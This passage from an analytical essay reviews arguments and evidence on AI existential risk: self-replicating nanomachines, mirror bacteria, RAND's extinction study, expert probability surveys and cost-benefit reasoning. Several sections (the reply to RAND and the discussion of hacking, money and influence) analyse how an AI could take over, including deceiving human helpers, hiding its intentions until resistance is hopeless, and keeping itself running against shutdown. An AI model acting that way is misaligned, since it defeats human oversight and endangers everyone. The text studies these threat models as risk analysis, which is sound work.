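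To heat the oceans to boiling point within a year, the machines would need about 100 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, or more than 800,000 times the power that humanity uses. Generators that started with humanity's present power output and doubled in number every hour would reach that level after about twenty doublings, in less than a day. Seawater contains more than enough fusion fuel, so the scenario depends on whether such generators could be built. Nobody has built even a large commercial fusion power station, and the story is not evidence that a superintelligence could fit one into a tiny machine that copies itself.

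### Machines that eat living things

The fear of self-copying machines goes back to K. Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), the book that made molecular nanotechnology famous. Drexler imagined machines the size of bacteria that build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. He warned that these artificial "bacteria" might outcompete real ones, spread on the wind and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". He thought a simple laboratory accident could start the process, which people soon called the "gray goo problem".

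Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the fear to a wider public in April 2000 with an essay in *Wired*, "Why the future doesn't need us". Joy worried about robots, engineered organisms and nanomachines because, unlike bombs, all three might copy themselves, and a single one could become billions. He also thought that small groups might be able to make them without the rare materials and large factories that nuclear weapons require. He proposed giving up the most dangerous lines of research.

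That same month, Freitas (2000) made the first serious attempt to calculate how fast the machines could work, in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* ("ecophagy" means eating the environment). He first argues that ordinary rock contains far too little energy to power them, whereas living things contain both energy and carbon, the main building material in most designs. Gray goo would therefore consume the biosphere but leave the planet itself intact.

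Freitas estimates that a simple replicator might copy itself in about 100 seconds, compared with 15 to 20 minutes for the fastest bacteria. At that rate, if nothing else limited them, the descendants of a single machine weighing about two billionths of a billionth of a kilogram could convert all the world's living matter in a little over two hours. Shortages of some elements would slow them down. A shortage of sulphur, the scarcest element relative to what existing designs need, might make each copy take up to 41 times as long. Wind would take weeks to carry the machines around the world from a single starting point, although Freitas doesn't consider this a firm limit.

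Waste heat is the strictest limit. Every machine gives off heat as it rearranges molecules, and the Earth can lose heat to space only by getting hotter. If the last doubling of the population releases energy E over a time t, the average surface temperature T satisfies

E/t + P = 4πR²εσT⁴,

where P is the power of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, R is the Earth's radius, ε measures how well its surface radiates heat, and σ is a physical constant. The faster the machines finish, the smaller t is and the hotter the planet becomes. For machines that give off 100 million joules for each kilogram they build, Freitas's figures are approximately these:

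| Average surface temperature | Shortest time for the last doubling |
|---|---|
| 12°C (about 4°C above the model's normal temperature) | 19 months |
| 27°C | 4 months |
| 47°C | 6 weeks |
| 100°C | 12 days |

Above 100°C, the water in living things boils and the machines can no longer use chemistry that needs liquid water. At higher temperatures still, the biomass they feed on catches fire. Freitas concludes that machines slow enough to keep the warming to about 4°C would need about 20 months to consume the biosphere. Faster machines would run hotter and be easier to detect. On these assumptions, machines could consume the biosphere in Drexler's "matter of days" only if they heated the planet enough for everyone to notice.

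The result depends heavily on the efficiency of the machines. If they gave off a thousandth as much heat, they could complete the last doubling in about 17 minutes without boiling any water. Freitas knew of no design that could achieve this, and he thought early machines were unlikely to be much more efficient than the enzymes in living cells, which have had billions of years to evolve. That is a reasonable guess about what human engineers could build, but it is less reliable for a superintelligence, whose designs might be far better than any Freitas considered, though still limited by the laws of thermodynamics.

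A warning is also useful only to people who can act on it. Freitas expects defenders to have nanotechnology as sophisticated as the attacker's, which might not be true if one AI were far ahead of everyone else. Freitas and Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004) repeats his conclusion that defences should be feasible but would take significant effort to develop and deploy. It also reports Joy's objection that a defensive shield would itself be too dangerous to use.

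Drexler later withdrew the part of his warning about accidents. In a 2004 paper, "Safe exponential manufacturing", he and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing doesn't need free-roaming replicators. Fixed machines in something like a small factory would be more efficient and could not function in the wild. Drexler also said he wished he had never used the term "gray goo". Freitas had already argued that machines able to eat the biosphere were highly unlikely to arise solely by accident, because they would be so hard to design. Neither Drexler nor Freitas showed that a deliberate attempt would fail, so the remaining danger is that a person or an AI would build such machines on purpose.

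### Mirror life

The most prominent recent warning about a self-replicating threat to the biosphere concerns mirror bacteria. Many of the molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and all known organisms use the same set. Mirror bacteria would use the opposite set. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise them and that predators might be unable to eat them. The scientists could not rule out that mirror bacteria would spread through many ecosystems and cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They recommended against creating mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerged that the danger was not real.

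The warning was unusually credible because some of the signatories had been working towards mirror cells and gave up that goal. Mirror bacteria are also a more plausible threat than gray goo in one respect, because ordinary bacteria already copy themselves and live almost anywhere, whereas nobody has made a nanomachine that does either. However, nobody has made a mirror bacterium, and its effects on real ecosystems are unknown. The scientists thought that nobody would be able to make one for at least a decade. An intelligence explosion could shorten that time, though slow experiments on living cells would limit the gain.

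### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

In May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of whether an AI could kill every human, not whether it would want to. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and his colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity". They did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

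They examined nuclear war, disease and deliberate heating of the climate. They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction through nuclear war, even if it launched all of the world's 12,000-plus warheads. That is about one warhead for every 670,000 people, who are spread across the planet. The fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and the fallout could not contaminate all the usable farmland. Vermeer expects that some people would survive even the nuclear winter and might eventually rebuild.

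Disease was harder to dismiss. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 5,000 survivors, a pandemic would have to kill about 99.99994% of humanity. He believes engineered pathogens could probably come close to 100% lethality, but some communities would cut themselves off as soon as they understood the danger. An AI would have to find and kill those people in some other way. RAND could not determine whether extinction was likely in this scenario, but could not rule it out, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

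The climate scenario came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Carbon dioxide alone would not make the whole Earth uninhabitable, since people could move towards the poles. But industry can make other gases that trap far more heat and last for centuries or longer. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred million tonnes, less than the world's annual production of plastic, would leave people nowhere to live. RAND, as quoted in The Sociable, calls this "a true extinction threat" but admits it is unclear how AI would help bring it about. Anyone making the gases would have to run a huge chemical industry and hide its purpose from governments that monitor the atmosphere.

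RAND concluded that none of these scenarios could lead to extinction by accident. An AI would need four things:

- the aim of causing human extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to stay undetected for long enough
- the ability to keep itself running without people.

The last requirement rules out most of the quick scenarios for now. If a pandemic killed the people who run power stations and data centres, the AI would lose its electricity before it could find and kill the survivors. Even an AI that did not care about its own survival would have to last long enough to kill everyone. It would need robots that could maintain the grid, repair machines and reach remote places, or people willing to do this work for it.

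The second and third requirements are closer to being met, given how quickly AI agents are gaining access to computers and money. But the 2026 International AI Safety Report, cited in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), found that present systems cannot make humanity lose control. To do so, they would have to become much better at planning on their own over long periods, hiding what they do and resisting attempts to shut them down. Axios adds that some recent AI agents have already acted maliciously without being instructed to. Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to.

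The word "conclusively" makes RAND's hypothesis difficult to refute. A scenario that might well work, such as the one involving disease, does not count against it until somebody can show that it would work. RAND also analysed its scenarios mostly one at a time, though it acknowledged that an attacker might combine them. A pathogen would not need to be so lethal if something else killed the survivors. A few thousand survivors of a collapse would be enough to revive the species in good conditions, but they might die out in the next natural disaster. The study is therefore good evidence that extinction is harder to cause than people often assume, but weaker evidence that a very capable attacker would fail.

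### An AI that is already in control

The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise public awareness of such dangers, published a reply called *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. The first of its two main objections is that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to the three methods in the study. People who try to list the options of something much more intelligent than they are will probably miss some. This is a fair objection to any claim that extinction is impossible, but it doesn't show that extinction is likely, because one could appeal to unknown methods to predict that an AI would succeed at almost anything.

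The second objection is more important. Conquerors rarely kill everyone in the territory they want. In May 1940 the German bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. The Observatory calculates that killing about 0.01% of the population was enough to gain control. An AI might also gain control with little violence, by manipulating what people believe or by paying them to work for it. Once in control of the world, it could cause extinction "by any means and over any timespan".

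Given time, an AI in control could overcome most of the obstacles that RAND identified. It would not have to hide a chemical industry, because nobody could stop it from building one. It could keep people alive to maintain its power stations until it had robots to replace them. Isolated communities would not be safe, since it could search for them for centuries.

RAND asked whether an AI could kill everyone while people were still able to fight back. The Observatory asks whether an AI could gain control, after which killing everyone would be fairly easy if that was its aim. Their conclusions can both be right, because nearly all the difficulty in the second route is in the takeover. RAND also deliberately left out existential catastrophes that people survive, such as a permanent loss of control.

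Rotterdam is a poor guide to how difficult the takeover would be. The figure of 0.01% excludes the soldiers who died in the fighting, and the Dutch surrendered to a large army that was already inside the country and could occupy it. Most of them could expect to survive, and their allies kept fighting and eventually freed them. An AI would have to subdue the whole world, at first without an army, and people who believed it meant to kill them would have little reason to surrender. It would therefore have to hide its intentions until resistance was hopeless, an ability RAND thought an AI would need anyway.

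### Hacking, money and influence

Bostrom's original argument for existential risk relied on a superintelligence having extraordinary powers and a decisive strategic advantage. Later authors have tried to make the argument without an intelligence explosion. In a 2021 report on AI systems that seek power, Joseph Carlsmith relied on more ordinary abilities, such as hacking, earning money, coordinating with other systems, influencing people and getting access to weapons. In the final part of his paper on the singularity, Thorstad replies that nobody has shown in enough detail how such abilities would give an AI the power to destroy humanity or permanently limit its future. He points out that even someone who fired every existing nuclear weapon with the aim of killing everyone would probably fall far short. A rogue AI that could crash markets, mislead voters or misfire missiles would be very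 dangerous, but defenders of the argument would still have to explain how it could use those abilities to cause an existential catastrophe.

People have taken over countries with little more than money, persuasion and organised followers. But no dictator has ever controlled the whole world, and all have depended on soldiers and officials who expected to benefit, or at least to survive. An AI that meant to kill everyone would also depend on human helpers at first. It would have to deceive them about what they were working towards, or replace them with machines before they found out.

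Thorstad's objection places the burden of proof on people who predict catastrophe and is a good reply to anyone who claims catastrophe is nearly certain. It is less effective against Chalmers, whose argument requires only a non-negligible chance of catastrophe. A critic who rejects even that chance would have to show that an AI with these abilities would almost certainly fail to gain lasting control, and RAND's results do not show this.

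The objection also weakens as the intelligence explosion gets larger. Thorstad accepts that an AI with the extraordinary powers Bostrom describes would be much harder to resist, though he doubts that one will exist. But even a sharp, temporary acceleration might produce robots able to run power stations and factories without human help. An AI that controlled enough of these robots would no longer need people to keep it running, so it would lose one of its strongest practical reasons to keep them alive.

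## What probabilities do experts give, and can they be trusted?

There are no data on how often civilisations survive building superintelligence, so most published probabilities of an AI catastrophe come from asking people what they think. Chalmers made an early count of opinions in his 2012 reply to 26 commentaries on his paper. About four held that a singularity was likely, and about eleven more leaned that way or at least discussed it sympathetically. Three were mildly sceptical and about seven thoroughly so. He did not place the remaining one, which was about consciousness.

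This is weak evidence, because it counts only commentators who had something to write about the subject. Chalmers also remarks that only three of the seven thorough sceptics engaged with his argument in detail. The count also covers only whether a singularity will happen, not whether it would be a disaster. Ray Kurzweil, one of the four believers, famously expects it to go well.

### What the surveys found

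In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, with 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and AI policy. Members of the public answer the same questions, as do superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events such as elections and wars. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 of the experts answered that early round, including 97 who worked at think tanks and 63 computer scientists.

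The ninth round ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) explains that panellists estimated the chance of AI directly causing a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. If progress is slow and AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, the median expert puts the risk at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid and AI by 2030 can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%. In the rapid scenario, the median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe on that scale from any cause by 2100 at 15%.

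A tenth of humanity is more than 800 million people, but their deaths would still leave over 7 billion alive. Extinction within five years would count as such a catastrophe, so a consistent respondent must give it an equal or lower probability. A permanent loss of control to machines without any deaths would not count.

The panellists thought smaller disasters much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public gave 35%.

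*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a different method, a Delphi study, with 272 experts in late 2025. Participants in a Delphi study give estimates, see how the rest of the group answered, and then revise. After three rounds, the experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The study defined "catastrophic" much more loosely than LEAP did, which helps explain why its results sound far more alarming. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) gives the definition as more than a million deaths, civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, or more than $100 billion in losses, an amount that single hurricanes have exceeded.

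The largest set of answers from AI researchers on extinction itself is older. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI venues. One group of 1,321 estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 5%, but a minority gave very high answers, which raised the mean to 16.2%. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome about as bad as extinction. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, repeated it in 2024 but had not published the results by the end of October 2025.

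The researchers also considered the argument for an intelligence explosion, which holds that if AI did nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent thought this argument was about as likely as not to be broadly correct, and that answer was the same in 2016, 2022 and 2023. AI changed greatly over those years, so the steady answers suggest that respondents relied more on their general outlook than on new evidence.

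The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 gave people more time to think. Its 169 forecasters, about half of them superforecasters, worked through four stages of discussion between June and October, according to an account Rose Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, report that the median probability given for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The middle half of the experts gave estimates from 0.25% to 12%, and the middle half of the superforecasters from almost nothing to 1%.

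| Source | Who answered | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Grace and colleagues | AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, at any time | 5% |
| Grace and colleagues | AI researchers, 2023 | The same, within 100 years | 5% |
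| Forecasting Research Institute | Mixed experts, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100, slow progress | 2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Mixed experts, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100, rapid progress | 10% |

Prominent individuals in AI research or AI safety differ even more. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) collects guesses ranging from 0% (Yann LeCun) through about 50% (Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano) to almost 100% (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy).

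### Why the numbers differ

The estimates differ partly because people were answering different questions, but wording matters even when the outcome is nearly the same. Grace and her colleagues gave some respondents a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by human *inability to control* AI. Any such disaster would also be caused by AI advances, which is what the broad question asked about, so the narrower answer should be no higher. Its median was 10%, twice the median for the broad question. Each respondent saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the two medians cannot both be right.

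Grace and colleagues report a related experiment with a far larger effect. Karger and colleagues found that college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how they were asked. The lower estimates came from people who first read examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then had to answer in the form "1 in X".

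Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* against the idea that researchers who write 5% mean something tiny. Someone who meant 0.0001% and felt obliged to enter a whole number, she says, would enter 0 or 1. Many respondents also gave 10% or 50%, and it would be odd if those were confused attempts at tiny numbers. That seems right for AI researchers, who use probabilities at work, but it doesn't tell us which answer format produces more accurate estimates.

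Estimates also depend on who is asked. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), an audience at Harvard University answered almost the same question as the AI researchers, and its median answer before the event was in the 40% to 60% band. The paper attributes the gap between the two groups mainly to the kind of people who attend such events, but also to a change in the wording, the use of bands, and two more years of AI progress.

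Only 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted took its 2023 survey, so critics have suspected that it too over-represents people who worry about AI, though to a lesser degree. Grace has good evidence against the simplest form of this objection. The invitation did not mention risk, and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median probability, 5%, as everyone else. The result therefore did not come from people who worry about AI professionally, although some researchers may not have replied because they find such questions silly.

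The respondents also picture AI differently. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning and found that they fell into two groups, those who regard AI as a controllable tool that people can switch off if it misbehaves and those who regard it as a potential agent that will develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation. The least worried tended to know the least about ideas from AI safety research. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on.

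Field suggests that better explanations would narrow the disagreement. But people may study AI safety because they are already worried, in which case teaching others about it might change little. Participants in the tournament had months and a financial incentive to persuade one another, yet few changed their minds, and a follow-up study traced much of the disagreement to differences in worldview that go beyond AI.

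Forecasters also make different assumptions about how people will respond. Some LEAP panellists thought that smaller disasters would prompt protective measures before anything killed a tenth of humanity. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gives the example of a large asteroid heading for the Earth. People would try to deflect it, and a forecaster who trusted them to succeed would put the risk of extinction near zero, even though the asteroid would still need to be deflected. A low estimate for AI may similarly reflect confidence that other people will prevent a catastrophe.

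### Counting steps and counting routes

Two people who agree about every detail can still reach different totals if they break up the problem differently. A sceptic typically lists what must happen for a catastrophe to occur. Suppose there are five necessary steps: AI research becomes fully automated, the resulting explosion goes far enough, the systems have dangerous aims, people fail to stop them, and the damage is permanent. If each step has a probability of 0.6 given the ones before it, the total is

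0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.08, or 8%.

If each step has a probability of 0.8, the combined probability is 33%. Someone could easily hesitate between "somewhat likely" and "quite likely" at every step, and that choice changes the answer by a factor of four.

Multiplying the probabilities of separate steps tends to push estimates down. Ten steps at 0.8 each give about 11%, although some of them may be almost certain once the earlier ones have happened. For example, if machines have dangerous aims and enough power, the probability that people fail to stop them may be much higher than it looks in isolation. A step may also be unnecessary, since a war between states with AI weapons does not require the machines to have dangerous aims.

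A pessimist is more likely to list separate ways for things to go wrong, such as a takeover, an engineered pandemic, a war between great powers and a slow loss of control. The chance of avoiding disaster is then the chance of avoiding every one of them. If there are four independent routes, each with a probability of 8%, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − 0.92⁴ ≈ 0.28, or 28%.

If there are four independent routes, each with a 33% probability, the probability that at least one occurs is 80%. The same method can therefore give anything from 8% to 80%, depending on whether each step is assigned a probability of 0.6 or 0.8 and whether there is one route or four.

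Independence is usually the weakest assumption here. If all four routes depend on the same first step, which has a probability of 0.6, the 28% total falls to about 26%, and no number of extra routes could raise it above 60%. If they share the first three steps, the total falls to 18%. The combined probability of the 18 risks in the Delphi study depends even more on how much they overlap. If each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If the same few events would set off most of them, it could be little more than 10%.

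### Are the numbers fit for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists then at Princeton, argue that governments should not act on any of these figures. They see three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic and think none works for extinction from AI.

Forecasters can estimate some risks from past cases. Insurers, for example, know how often drivers crash because they have records of many similar drivers, but there is no such set of cases for AI catastrophes. People have proposed comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but we can learn little from these about whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

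A forecaster can instead rely on a well-tested theory. This works for asteroids, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can calculate from the physics how often a huge one should occur. There is no comparable theory of technical progress and government.

That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They show that even a good forecasting record is almost no evidence of how well someone estimates rare events. Suppose one forecaster always states the true probability, and another does the same except that she never goes below 1%. She would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. Yet if the true probabilities of the events they forecast were spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell from their scores that she was worse under one common scoring rule, and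 about a trillion under another.

They also give reasons to suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to go into AI research, and people who fear extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Scoring rules may also discourage very low estimates, since one popular rule gives forecasters an infinite penalty if an event they assigned zero probability happens.

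The argument about track records is convincing, but it shows only that nobody could detect an exaggeration, not that there is one. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that there are also reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, but deliberately leave them aside. They think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict people's freedom, because a government should be able to justify such restrictions to the people affected.

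Grace's main reply is that there is no alternative to guessing. A government that decides whether to hurry a technology or regulate it is already betting on how large the benefits and harms will be. If a $1 billion precaution would certainly prevent a $1 trillion disaster, a government that weighs only expected costs and refuses to pay is treating the chance of disaster as less than one in a thousand, even if nobody has written down a number. Narayanan and Kapoor also make a forecast when they say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. One of their readers objected that if uncertainty weakens the case for restrictions, it also weakens confidence that restrictions would be harmful.

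The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, adds that risk managers have always had to work with rough and disputed probabilities. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000 per flight, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman consulted put it at about 1 in 100. Although nobody had statistics from many launches, the engineers' estimate was close to the shuttle's final record of two disasters in 135 flights. But they had worked on the shuttle, as Price acknowledges, whereas nobody has worked on a superintelligence.

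Price places the burden of proof on those who dismiss the danger, because wrongly ignoring it could allow a preventable catastrophe that kills billions of people. Narayanan and Kapoor apply a similar principle, but the error they fear is imposing costly, unnecessary restrictions.

Every decision implies a probability, but that doesn't make the published estimates any better. A government can sometimes avoid choosing among them. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible, and their critical reader accepts this as long as the policies would also be adequate if the risk were high. The estimates matter most for measures that fail one of these tests, such as stopping AI development altogether, but a guess is least satisfactory as a justification for those measures.

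### When the argument itself may be wrong

If high estimates rest on guesswork, it may seem safer to trust an argument that concludes the risk is tiny. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, which appeared in a journal in 2010, explain why this can be a mistake. An argument that puts a catastrophe at one in a billion gives the probability only on the assumption that the argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument's being sound. The probability we actually want is

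P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A),

where P(X | A) means the probability of X if A is true. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the argument contains a serious flaw, and that the risk would then also be one in a thousand. The second part of the sum is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The true risk is therefore about a thousand times the stated one, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error.

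One flawed argument in a thousand is a modest assumption. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Experts also make mistakes when lives depend on the answer. In 1954 American physicists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

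Their main examples are particle colliders, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. One safety analysis used about 30 steps to conclude that the danger from a hypothetical substance called strange matter was less than two in a billion per year of operation. If each step had one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a later collider, but no human calculation is reliable enough to support a number that small.

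However, the possibility of error does not by itself make a risk large. The result depends on how dangerous the world would be if the argument failed. For an argument that puts the risk at one in a billion and has one chance in a thousand of being flawed, the possibilities include these:

| Risk if the argument is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | about 2 in a billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
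| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Certain | about 1 in 1,000 |

Even if a flaw in the argument made catastrophe certain, the overall risk could not exceed the chance of a flaw by more than one in a billion. Finding an error may also leave the estimated risk as low as before, or lower. Tegmark and Bostrom found that the collider argument had ignored a bias, which is that people can only observe a planet that has survived. After correcting for it, they put the risk at less than one in a trillion per year. A second, independent argument for safety also helps. If each argument has a one in a thousand chance of failing, the chance that both fail is one in a million.

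Ord and colleagues consider the objection that their reasoning would rule out every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They answer that there is no plausible way it could do so, and that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to be fatal. AI is different because people have described ways it could cause a catastrophe, even if many of the steps are doubtful.

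For AI, the formula most changes the estimates of people who claim to be nearly certain. Suppose a critic argues that growth will fade because r is below 1, and puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a million. Measurements of r are so uncertain that the critic should be given at least, say, a one in ten chance of being wrong. If the risk in that case were 1%, the overall risk would be about one in a thousand. The same correction applies to an argument that catastrophe is 99% likely. If there is a one in five chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk would then be 10%, the overall risk falls to about 81%.

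The formula changes moderate estimates much less. A superforecaster who puts the risk of extinction at 0.38%, but allows a 10% chance that her reasoning is wrong and the AI experts' 3% is right, should raise her estimate only to about 0.64%.

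## Does a small chance of catastrophe justify acting now?

In his 2012 reply, Chalmers gave numbers for the modest version of his argument. He wrote that if there is even a 1% chance of a singularity in the next century, at least about a hundred people should be thinking hard about it now. That was about one in 70 million people then alive. He admitted that their thinking might not improve the outcome much, but argued that nobody could judge that in a reasoned way without a good deal of thinking first.

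Chalmers was answering two commentators who thought other subjects mattered more. By Chalmers's account, McDermott (2012), in *Response to ‘The Singularity’ by David Chalmers*, gave priority to environmental catastrophe followed by nuclear war. Dennett (2012), in *The Mystery of David Chalmers*, called thinking about the singularity "a singularly imprudent pastime" because it draws attention away from our growing dependence on the internet. Chalmers replied that a topic can be important even if another is more important, and that a hundred people working on the singularity would still leave thousands for the internet and millions for the environment.

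This argument answers anyone who thinks the singularity deserves no attention. It helps less in deciding what the next person should work on. In 2012 the subject was so neglected that a newcomer had a fair chance of noticing something important, probably a better chance than the millionth person to work on the environment. Far more than a hundred people now work on the risks of advanced AI, so anyone who wants more people or money for this work has to make that comparison again.

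It is still very easy to justify giving the risk some thought. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that people who find the arguments against a singularity convincing may still be wrong, so they have reason to discuss it even if they consider it very improbable. Price suggests using commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. Almost every published estimate of that risk is far above this limit. But the standard only helps us identify which risks are too large to ignore. Airlines meet it while charging fares that passengers will pay, and nobody knows what it would cost to make AI equally safe.

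### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* made a complaint similar to Dennett's. It urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks such as bias and misinformation. Price replied that regulators have to deal with both present and future risks, and that decisions made now may limit what people can do later.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether worry about existential risk from AI displaces worry about its immediate harms. They ran three survey experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing.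 Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

The headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they made people rate AI as more capable of causing such harms. The second experiment gave the critics some support, because participants who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. However, this result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. Participants in every group of the third experiment considered immediate harms more likely than existential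 ones.

These results are good evidence that frightening headlines don't make the public forget about bias or job losses. They are weaker evidence about governments and universities. A person can worry more about one danger without worrying less about another, but legislatures have limited time and universities have limited research money. The experiments also tested only a single, brief exposure, whereas people have been reading about AI and extinction for years.

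### An example with 80,000 lives

The case for spending money depends on how much good it would do. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a singularity and a 10% chance that it causes human extinction if it comes. The baseline risk is then one in 1,000. Now suppose that some research or precaution would remove one hundredth of that risk. Counting only the 8 billion or so people now alive, the expected number of lives saved is

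8 billion × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 80,000.

The calculation leaves out everyone who might live later, who could be astronomically numerous. The result is proportional to each input, so it can change a great deal:

| Change to the example | Lives saved in expectation |
|---|---|
| None | 80,000 |
| The chance of a singularity is 50% | 4 million |
| The chance of extinction if it comes is 1% | 8,000 |
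| The work removes one ten-thousandth of the risk | 800 |
| All three inputs are ten times lower | 80 |

A tenfold error matters equally in any input, but we know much less about some inputs than others. There are surveys and models for the first two, however unreliable, but almost nothing for the third, the share of the risk that a given piece of work would remove. Some work may even increase the risk, in which case the expected number of lives saved is negative.

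The figure of 80,000 lives is an average rather than a likely outcome, because the work has a one in 100,000 chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. People who distrust expected value when probabilities are small may therefore reject the calculation. Their worry is the one behind Pascal's mugging.

If the work cost $1 billion, it would save a life for every $12,500. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules, so by their standard this would be an excellent investment. But if malaria prevention could save a life for $5,000, the same $1 billion would save 200,000 people, and the work on AI would be the better choice only if it cost less than $400 million. McDermott and Dennett's objection is most persuasive in this form, because it applies even if the risk is real and depends only on what else the money could do.

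Governments already spend far more than $5,000 to save a life, so work on AI compares more favourably for them. In a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis implies governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, including nuclear wars and pandemics. They think democratic governments cannot use the argument from future generations to guide policy, because it would also require extreme sacrifices from people now alive.

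### Jones's estimate

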